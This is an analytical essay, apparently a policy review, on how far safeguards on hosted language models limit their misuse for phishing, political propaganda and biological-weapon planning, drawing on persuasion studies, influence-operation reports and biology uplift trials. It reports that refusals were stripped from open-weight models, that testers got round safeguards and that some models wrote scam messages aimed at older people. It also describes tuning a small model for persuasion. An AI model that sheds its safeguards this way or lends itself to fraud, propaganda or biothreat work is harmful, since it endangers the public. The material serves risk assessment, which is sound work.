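A perfect safeguard on the hosted model would push this fraudster back to the small one, sparing 20 of the 100 victims and cutting the profit by about a sixth. Better spam filters that halved the number of messages reaching readers would spare 50 victims, and the fraudster would lose money with either model. Without better filters, the hosted model is still worth paying for in this example, even though the small one is good enough to make the scam profitable, because the hosted model brings in 20 more victims and needs only 12 to cover its extra cost.

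Real filters may do better or worse than this. Many email programs blocked the ordinary spam that Heiding and colleagues tried to use as their control email until the researchers toned it down. But when Czybik and colleagues tested their attacks on the Braunschweig university's commercial filter, it flagged only one of 3,949 emails. They note that the filter could have caught the emails by the senders' names once somebody spotted the campaign. Because the text reveals so little, they put more weight on limiting the damage after a click, for instance by requiring a second form of identification at login.

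### Where a stronger model may still pay

Stronger models could make phishing more effective than small models do. In Braunschweig, a human researcher's emails drew more than twice as many clicks as those written by small models. If a better model could write as well as that researcher, a fraudster would get about 14 more clicks per hundred emails at almost no extra cost. In a small trial by Czybik and colleagues, ChatGPT produced better profiles than their local models.

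They also found that people with the most information online were the least likely to fall for a personalized email. Only 6.3% of them clicked, compared with more than 12% of people with less. The researchers attribute this to their models handling long profiles badly, writing in generalities instead of using the most revealing details. People with a large public presence may also be warier. But if the researchers are right, a stronger model would improve most at fooling prominent people, whom spear phishers most want to catch.

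Hosted models improved quickly at writing phishing emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that 30–44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, while 69–79% clicked on emails that people had designed with an expert method. In another experiment a year later, the AI-written emails matched the human ones. The two experiments differed in too many ways for a comparison to measure the improvement, but better models probably explain some of it.

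Deceiving someone in conversation demands more of a model than writing a single email, because it has to keep its story consistent and respond to doubts. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of security tests from Meta, had models try to deceive a simulated victim over several messages. Human graders gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90 for persuasion, Meta's Llama 3 405B 2.62, and the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B 1.53, which is between "poor" and "very poor". Those gaps are much wider than the ones for single emails. Yet an AI judge placed Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, close behind GPT-4 Turbo and ahead of the much larger Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a similar test in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 succeeded in 24% of attempts and the 405-billion-parameter version in 14%. The 70B model also served as the victim and the judge, so I would not put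 much weight on its higher score.

Live voice fraud requires quick replies and a consistent story. Mishra and colleagues describe an automated phone scammer that an earlier team built on a hosted model. It extracted sensitive information even from people who had been told to expect an attempt. Mishra and colleagues' own results on phone scams concern scripts, which a small model can write in advance. Carrying on a live conversation is harder, and they did not test whether a small model could do it.

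### Which models fraudsters choose

Fraudsters still use hosted services, which companies monitor, so small local models probably don't give them everything they want. One of the two WormGPTs from 2025 ran on Grok, although CyberScoop reports that sellers usually build such products from open-weight models. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI said it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks that used its models, though some may not have been involved in fraud. They also worked with Reuters journalists who documented scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminals force abducted people to defraud strangers with the help of language models.

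Hosted services are attractive to scammers because they need no graphics card, they write well in many languages, and in 2025 several of them readily wrote scam messages. Heiding and Lermen asked six leading models for scam messages aimed at older people, using four styles of request. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four, including the hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, complied at least 70% of the time with one or more styles.

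This evidence probably overstates the share of misuse that involves hosted models, because a company can report only the misuse it sees on its own servers. A fraudster who runs a model locally leaves no such record, which is why Czybik and colleagues assumed that a careful attacker would do so. Because data are scarce, as Bengio and colleagues noted, nobody can say with confidence how misuse is split between hosted and local models.

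Still, the safeguards on hosted services apply to the fraudsters who use them. A company can interrupt a campaign by closing their accounts, and may learn who is behind it. Fraudsters who send bulk email can then switch to a small model and carry on much as before, but those who spend weeks winning a victim's trust may lose more by switching, at least until a model without safeguards can hold the conversation equally well.

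## Political propaganda from old and small language models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. The company worried that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI then released the larger versions one at a time over nine months and watched for misuse in between. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November.

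OpenAI found very little misuse of GPT-2. Some people on public forums discussed misusing it, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments are much harder to monitor. They also noted that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing text from the model without a lot of human supervision. GPT-2 may not have been capable enough for propaganda, in which case withholding it did not prevent any.

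Withholding the model could not have worked for long. Students at Brown University published a similar one before OpenAI had finished its staged release, partly to show that they could. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the results. The staged release set off a debate, though *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended the approach years later.

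### GPT-3 against real propaganda

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, could write usable propaganda. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues started with six short articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. For each one, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the article's main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style, then had it write three new articles.

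In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person first said whether they agreed with the main claims of four of the articles without reading anything, then read articles on the other two topics and said whether they agreed with their main claims. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall.

| What people read | Agreed with the claim |
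|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, minus two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with better prompts and the best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3 nearly matched the real propagandists without help, and a fluent English speaker could close the gap with a few minutes of editing. The last row overstates GPT-3's performance, because the researchers used the survey answers to identify the best article on each topic, while a propagandist would have to guess which was best. All of these figures come from people who answered immediately after reading an article the survey gave them, so the effect on someone scrolling past a headline would be much smaller.

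### Model size and a single message

GPT-3 was a hosted model, so OpenAI could have refused requests for propaganda. An attacker who wants to avoid hosted services could use a small open-weight model instead, but it may not do the job as well.

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 language models, from very small open-weight ones to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the best hosted models. The researchers gave all the open-weight base models the same post-training to make the effect of size easier to see. The models wrote 720 messages of roughly 200 words on ten American policy issues. The researchers then randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read one of these messages, a message written by a human, or nothing, and asked for their opinion on the issue.

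Persuasion grew with the logarithm of model size:

change in opinion = constant + 1.26 × ln(number of parameters),

measured in percentage points. Making a model ten times larger therefore adds 1.26 × ln 10, or about 2.9 points, whether it grows from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion or from 30 billion to 300 billion. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the leading models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth their size. Their curve doesn't really support that, because the 2.9-point difference it shows is half the average model's persuasive effect. Their direct comparisons support it better. Two small open-weight models, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 2 13B, did about as well as the hosted models, and no model significantly outperformed the human writers.

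Larger models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because the smallest ones more often wrote garbled text, drifted off topic or failed to argue for the assigned side. Once the researchers adjusted for these failures, size no longer reliably predicted persuasion. So for short political messages, the threshold is roughly the ability to write coherently and stick to the point, and the leading models of early 2024 already had the maximum score for that. Some small models did fall short. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which the small Claude Instant 1.2 changed far fewer minds than Claude 3.

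### Conversation and post-training

A model can use more of its abilities in a conversation, where it can answer objections, than in a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, each of which tried to persuade them of an assigned position. The conversations averaged nine minutes. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model, and over a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

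Post-training mattered more than size. On the fitted curve, each tenfold increase in the scale of a model's training adds 1.6 points. But two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points even though the researchers believe they were the same size.

The researchers also tried to make a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, more persuasive. They trained a reward model to score possible replies, using 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how people's opinions changed. At each turn, Llama produced at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, as high as that of the August 2024 GPT-4o. A much simpler method, fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, brought no measurable gain.

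Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way and bypass developers' safeguards. The experiment does not show this, because the reward model that chose every reply was a hosted model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. An attacker would need an open-weight substitute, which is probably feasible, and tens of thousands of conversations with measured results, which are harder to get.

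The open-weight models became more persuasive with little loss of accuracy, as the share of their claims that were accurate fell by only 2.2 points. On the same measure, the newer release of GPT-4o was 12.5 points below the older one. Models persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims, and the models that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive.

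### CopyCop's private models

The best-documented propaganda operation to run open-weight models on its own machines is a Russian-linked network of fake news sites, which the security company Recorded Future calls CopyCop and Microsoft calls Storm-1516. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (Recorded Future, 2025) attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from a Moscow think tank and Russian military intelligence. Dougan had earlier denied that his websites were part of a Russian influence operation (Recorded Future, 2024).

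The network's early sites published over 19,000 articles a month, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*. By June 2024, Recorded Future (2024) had found more than 1,000 invented journalists across 120 new sites. In the first nine months of 2025, the network set up at least 300 more sites, aimed mostly at France, Germany and the United States, and began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

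Recorded Future thinks the operators probably used one of two "uncensored" versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, modified to remove the model's refusals. Dougan mentioned an uncensored Llama at a Moscow event in January 2025, and a script shown in an interview with French media called software for running models locally. American officials and The Washington Post have said that military intelligence helped pay for the servers.

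The network mainly used the model to rewrite articles from real news outlets, and the model did this badly. One article ended with a note about what "this rewrite aims to provide", and another contained a request for clearer instructions. Recorded Future suspects that removing the model's refusals had made it worse at following instructions. Dougan complained that there were "no very good models" for amplifying Russian news. The network kept expanding despite these errors.

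Hardly anyone seems to have read the rewritten news. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* found little or no sharing of the new AI-written articles on social media as of early June 2024. Of 35 American-themed sites that the operators registered on a single day in January 2025, only six had carried one of the network's own fabricated stories or been mentioned on social media by that September. The other 29 contained only recycled news.

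### Writing and being read

The operators publish recycled news to make a site look like a real newspaper. They also publish fabricated stories on these sites, often with a forged document or a video of a fake whistleblower. Pro-Russian influencers spread the stories and bring in most of the audience.

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* describes three fake videos from the summer of 2026 about a new data centre. The first, which imitated the technology site TechCrunch, got few views. The third, which posed as a threat from the Iranian military, got more than 1.6 million views, 1.4 million of them from one account's post. That account's large following helped, and the more alarming subject may have too.

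Reach matters much more than prose, as an invented example illustrates. An article that persuades 5% of its 2,000 readers persuades 100 people. A better model that raised the rate to 8% would persuade 60 more. An influencer who raised the original article's readership to 200,000 would persuade 9,900 more.

Propaganda may not even be meant to persuade. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University explain how their team measured the attention that the Storm-1516 network attracts. They followed 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and his wife. Each story had a distinctive word that the team could use to track it on X. For example, almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together until the network claimed that his wife had gone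 on a shopping spree there, so the team counted the posts that mentioned both. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelensky.

The made-up shopping trip drew a lot of attention, but a keyword count would also include posts that mocked or debunked the story, and it doesn't measure whether anyone believed it. Still, even a debunking helps a little if the aim is to keep people talking about corruption in Kyiv. A person can invent 11 stories in an afternoon, so none of this requires a good language model.

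### What AI companies see

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes batches of posts that a Russian-linked operation, which OpenAI has banned, generated with ChatGPT. Some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. One cluster of accounts that criticised American technology and tariff policy stayed on a single platform and did not reach a wider audience, so OpenAI placed it in Category One. A fake Russian think tank with its own "sovereignty index" reached the bottom of Category Three, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).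 Its typical posts got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

The exception came in October 2026, when OpenAI put a Russian campaign in Latin America in Category Five, the highest rating it had given to any operation it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The campaign used AI mostly for paperwork, such as reports from its operators to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that local researchers produced much of the published material themselves, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. The most successful operation OpenAI has caught thus relied heavily on real people. An Iranian operation banned at the same time also got into established outlets,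 using seven fake Western journalists to place nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

### Coordinated personas

One might object that these operations used AI only to write text cheaply. Software could instead run thousands of fake personas that remember past exchanges, build followings over months, join real communities and support each other, so that a fringe opinion looks popular. Such a network would build its own audience instead of relying on an influencer's. Its personas could also hold conversations, which persuade people better than single messages do.

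Political propaganda campaigns already use AI for some of their work. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a Chinese campaign against dissidents and foreign critics that used thousands of fake accounts on scores of platforms, along with AI models run on its own machines. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts from China that invented American personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms.

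The argument is plausible, but so far it rests more on what models can do than on a documented success. The Chinese campaign still needed at least hundreds of staff. Fake accounts have to survive the platforms' efforts to remove them, and the people they approach have to want to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a long, fact-filled political discussion with a machine outside a paid survey. It is also unclear how capable the model would need to be. A small model can write a persuasive post, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether it could play the same person convincingly for months.

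### The elections of 2026

Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026 was a hard test for CopyCop's methods. ISD, a group that studies disinformation, recorded more than 30 of the network's campaigns against Armenia in the year to April 2026, more than against any other country. In *Noise Without Effect*, CheckFirst (2026) counted 56 of CopyCop's fake news sites aimed at Armenians. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the main target, won re-election. The campaign may have changed some votes, but not enough to defeat him.

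Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reports that for weeks before the American midterms in November, fake videos of celebrities urged people not to vote for Democrats, and that American intelligence blamed Russia. On 20 October, a video that falsely accused James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct drew more than 850,000 views within a day. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot then repeated the accusation to users who asked about it.

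Chatbots could therefore become a new way for propaganda to reach readers, whichever model wrote it. In 2026, few American adults used chatbots for information about the election. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% said they had. View counts and chatbot errors also don't show whether anyone voted differently as a result.

### What a safeguard could still prevent

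Safeguards on new models do almost nothing to prevent propaganda articles and posts, because small open-weight models could already write them by early 2024 and professional propagandists have those models. In one case OpenAI reported, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help in planning it.

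The case for safeguards is stronger for conversation. The March 2025 GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points. Llama 3.1 8B moved it by about 9 points with a hosted model choosing its replies and about 6 without. The figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small-scale propagandist without access to hosted models would have lost up to half of the effect. A government would lose less because it can run much larger open-weight models. Developers could also keep private the reward models trained for persuasion and their training data, since these supplied the small model's entire gain.

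The most-viewed posts in 2026 were videos, and experiments with text provide little evidence about video. As with abuse imagery, safeguards on video models may still be able to prevent more harm. The published accounts do not identify the tools used to make the Armenian and Texan fakes, so it is unclear from them whether a safeguard on a newer model would have made a difference.

Hosting a model still helps a company detect propaganda, as it does with fraud. OpenAI learned about the Latin American front organisation because its operators used ChatGPT for their internal reports. Social media platforms can also act against the accounts that spread propaganda. X suspended the account that posted the Talarico video, but only after hundreds of thousands of people had seen it.

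## Trials of language models against web search in biology

Weak models are enough for fraud and propaganda, but misuse in biology may require much stronger ones. If so, safeguards on new models could prevent more harm in biology. Researchers have studied how much models help with biology tasks by running uplift trials, which compare how well two groups do the same task, one with a language model and the web and the other with only the web.

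Web search is a hard baseline to beat. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that dangerous methods and troubleshooting advice were easier to find online than the company had realised. A model that only repeats this material does little more than save its user some time. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, notes that trials are rare because they are expensive, slow and ethically constrained.

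### An altered open model with no control group

In an early exercise, described in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to pretend to be terrorists and find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. The participants ranged from complete beginners to biology graduate students, and they had one to three hours. They could search the web and question two versions of Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta that is unaffected by safeguards on newer models. One version still had Meta's safeguards. Other developers had fine-tuned the second to answer anything, and the organisers had trained it further on virology papers.

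The organisers compared the chat logs with a private checklist of the information a person would need. The original model almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered one almost always tried to answer them. Nobody collected everything on the checklist, though one person came very close. Removing the safeguards cost about $200. The extra training on virology papers cost $20 and made no noticeable difference.

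Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents. Their exercise is weak evidence for this because no group used only the web. It compared a model that refuses with a version altered to stop refusing, so it measured the effect of tampering on refusals but does not show how much either version adds to a search engine. The organisers say that online resources and scientific publications already contain enough information to work out several routes to the virus.

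*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of an even earlier exercise with students, which involved some of the same researchers as this one. OpenAI also wrote that such work had not shown whether models make dangerous information easier to get than the internet does.

The participants' comments suggest a modest benefit. One found the models mostly useful as a starting point for searching, because they often cited papers that didn't exist. The organisers report that the altered model could guide a user through the easiest route in half an hour if the user could recognise its mistakes, which beginners usually can't.

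### Attack plans with and without a chatbot

The American research institute RAND added the missing control group. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which 12 teams of three each planned a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, a control team had only the internet, and two other teams each had the internet and one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. The suggested team included someone with experience of biology and someone with experience of language models. Teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

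Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9. The overall viability score was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), so a low score on either one reduced the result more than it would in an ordinary average. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it a viability score of 2.37 instead of the ordinary average of 2.88.

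| Teams | Number of teams | Average viability |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 |
| Extra teams new to both biology and language models, with a model | 2 | 1.69 |
| Extra team skilled at getting round safeguards, with model B | 1 | 5.24 |

Among the 12 main teams, those with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No team produced a satisfactory plan.

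Twelve plans are too few to estimate the effect precisely. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval (a range of effects compatible with the data) from about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the models could have improved the plans somewhat or made them considerably worse.

Both models still had their safeguards, which is a bigger problem for judging undefended models. Model A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. Model B answered more readily, but its users lost time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers. An undefended model would not have refused, so RAND's null result may be partly due to the safeguards.

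The result of the extra team with the highest score does not clearly confirm this. Its members knew how to defeat safeguards, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success on the biology mainly to diligent reading of academic papers. Its score is also inflated, since only four experts marked the plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

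### GPT-4 and the disputed correction

OpenAI tested individuals instead of teams. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet, so each of the four arms had 25 people. Everyone answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10.

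| Participants | Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | Gain in completeness with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask. But they also had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get round its safeguards. The experts' result is therefore a better indication of how much a model as capable as GPT-4 could help if it had no safeguards, at least for experts.

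OpenAI reported that none of these gains was statistically significant, and critics objected to how it reached that conclusion. A researcher who runs many tests will get some positive results by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual significance level of 0.05 by the number of tests. Five measures, five questions and two groups of participants make 50 possible comparisons, which would lower that level to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI said that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and so made no correction.

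The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that this was the test OpenAI should have run. He wrote that the correction suits researchers who search through data without a clear hypothesis, whereas this study was meant to answer one question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He also noted that on all five questions, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1-in-32 chance of happening.

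Marcus is right about the correction. Total accuracy was the obvious thing to test, and a method designed to avoid false alarms is a poor choice for a safety test, where missing a danger is worse. OpenAI made this last point itself. The coin comparison is weaker because the same 50 experts answered all five questions. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few better biologists, it would tend to do better on every question.

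He also overstates the importance of one question, on which four experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, compared with one without it. If those five scores were distributed at random among 50 people, at least four would be in the GPT-4 group about one time in six.

Even if the gain of 0.88 points out of 10 were statistically significant, it would not establish that GPT-4 was dangerous. Nobody knows whether a gain of that size brings an attacker appreciably closer to a weapon, and OpenAI admitted that it didn't know either. Walsh (2024) adds that the experiment tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything with it.

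### Claude without its safeguards

By 2025 the measured gains were much larger. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's safety tests, reported a trial in which people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 members. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

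| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | not given | 1.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The figure for Sonnet 3.7 comes from an earlier round of testing, which Deloitte re-marked using its updated scheme. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version of that model, which was probably less capable than the version Anthropic released.

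Every participant, including those who used Opus 4, made at least one critical mistake. Still, the result was close enough to Anthropic's danger threshold that the company released the model with stronger protections.

Anthropic does not explain what its ± figures mean, so it is unclear how reliable the results are. If the ± figures show how widely individual scores varied, chance is very unlikely to explain Opus 4's 38-point advantage. If they are standard errors, that advantage is borderline statistically significant, and Sonnet 4's 17-point advantage could easily be due to chance. The marking scheme is also secret. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, accept that some of this secrecy is justified, but note that it means outsiders must largely trust the company's account.

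These trials are not fully independent of one another. Peppin and colleagues list the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, as a partner in RAND's study, OpenAI's study and Anthropic's test of Claude 3.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) attributes the difference between its results and RAND's to improvement in models since 2023. Better models surely explain part of the difference, since Opus 4 outperformed Sonnet 4 under much the same conditions. But only RAND's teams had to deal with refusals, so the two trials would probably have produced different results even with the same model.

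The scores can also illustrate how much a safeguard on Opus 4 might prevent. It would lower an attacker's score by 38 points if their only alternative were the internet, but by only 21 if they could download a model as good as Sonnet 4 without safeguards.

### Novices in a laboratory

Someone who can plan how to make a virus may still be unable to make one, and for years the only trials in real laboratories were tiny. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people carry out basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and saw no sign of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared people who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with people who had only the internet. That pilot was also too small to produce statistically significant results.

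*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, with 153 people from around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had search engines, videos and online textbooks, so the trial is a good test of AI against those resources.

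Each participant worked alone in an equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

| Outcome | Web only | Web and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
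| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, which was completing the three core tasks. The gain in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly. Participants with AI also completed that task about six days sooner.

The AI group also tended to get further with the other tasks, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and 21 of them were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the web search group. After the trial, they combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't originally planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result,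 but it uses much more of the data.

Participants with AI came to see it as less useful as the weeks went by, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single language model.

### What a trial of 150 people can miss

Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the web-only group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. A trial of 150 people would have had about 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and so few people in either group finished them that the trial could detect only very large effects.

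Five people in the web-only group finished. For the AI group to do significantly better by the trial's own test, 13 of its 77 members would have had to finish. If AI doubled the odds of success, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12.3%, and only nine or ten people in the AI group would be expected to finish. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It would have missed a tripling of the odds about one time in four.

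The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the web-only success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The result is therefore compatible with AI lowering novices' success rate, having no effect, or raising it enough to worry biosecurity officials. The combined analysis is more informative because it shows that a tripling of success at the typical task is unlikely. The trial doesn't show that AI gave novices no help in the laboratory, nor that it gave them the skills of virologists.

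### Novices at a computer

Models of the same generation helped novices a great deal with work that could be done at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI and the web alone from task to task. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI.

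Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times its level without AI. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The effect is large by either measure, though much of it comes from the ten people who answered the written and multiple-choice questions. Some participants also had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than most novices.

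The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. The novices evidently overruled good answers or failed to ask for them. An attacker who learned when to trust a model might gain more than these novices did.

The one task on which AI did not help was a long virology exercise for which the organisers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Participants with only the web scored 58.2% and those with AI scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to search. The comparison is imperfect, since participants did not see all of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. But RAND's best team also got its biological knowledge from reading the right papers. Some of the help a language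 model gives a novice may simply be finding the right document, which a good librarian could also do.

### Whether hands-on skill is the obstacle

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as how a healthy culture looks or how firmly to handle a sample. Sceptics of AI-driven biological risk argue that lack of this knowledge stops amateurs, and that no chatbot can supply it. If they are right, the gains in planning and question-answering hardly matter.

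Biological attacks have been rare, which gives the sceptics some support. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years (about 0.02%) involved a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths in those 36 was zero. Information was available for much of that time, so something else probably held attackers back. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

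The best-known evidence on the other side is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio designed to measure practical troubleshooting. Its questions describe problems with laboratory work, often with a photograph, and Ho and Berg report that many explicitly rely on tacit knowledge. In the hardest version, each question comes with several statements, and test-takers score only if they mark every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed one time in 32.

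Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading reasoning model in the original study of the test beat 94% of the experts. According to Anthropic, Claude went from below the expert average to comfortably above it within a year. AI also raised the novices' scores in Zhang and colleagues' trial from 5.1% to 27.7%. (The experts in that comparison had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have held their scores down.)

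These scores refute the strong claim that tacit knowledge is beyond language models. Much of what people learn at the bench can evidently be written down, and models have learned it. But the experts' low average also shows how much the test differs from laboratory work. Virologists who answer only 22% of the questions correctly still run successful experiments, so a novice who matches their score with a model's help has not acquired their competence. Ho and Berg sensibly treat a poor score as good evidence that a model adds little risk, and a high score as ambiguous.

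The laboratory trials also weaken the sceptics' argument, because they suggest that basic hand skills are easier to pick up than many experts assumed. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the web-only group managed it. Everyone in Anthropic's small pilot also did surprisingly well.

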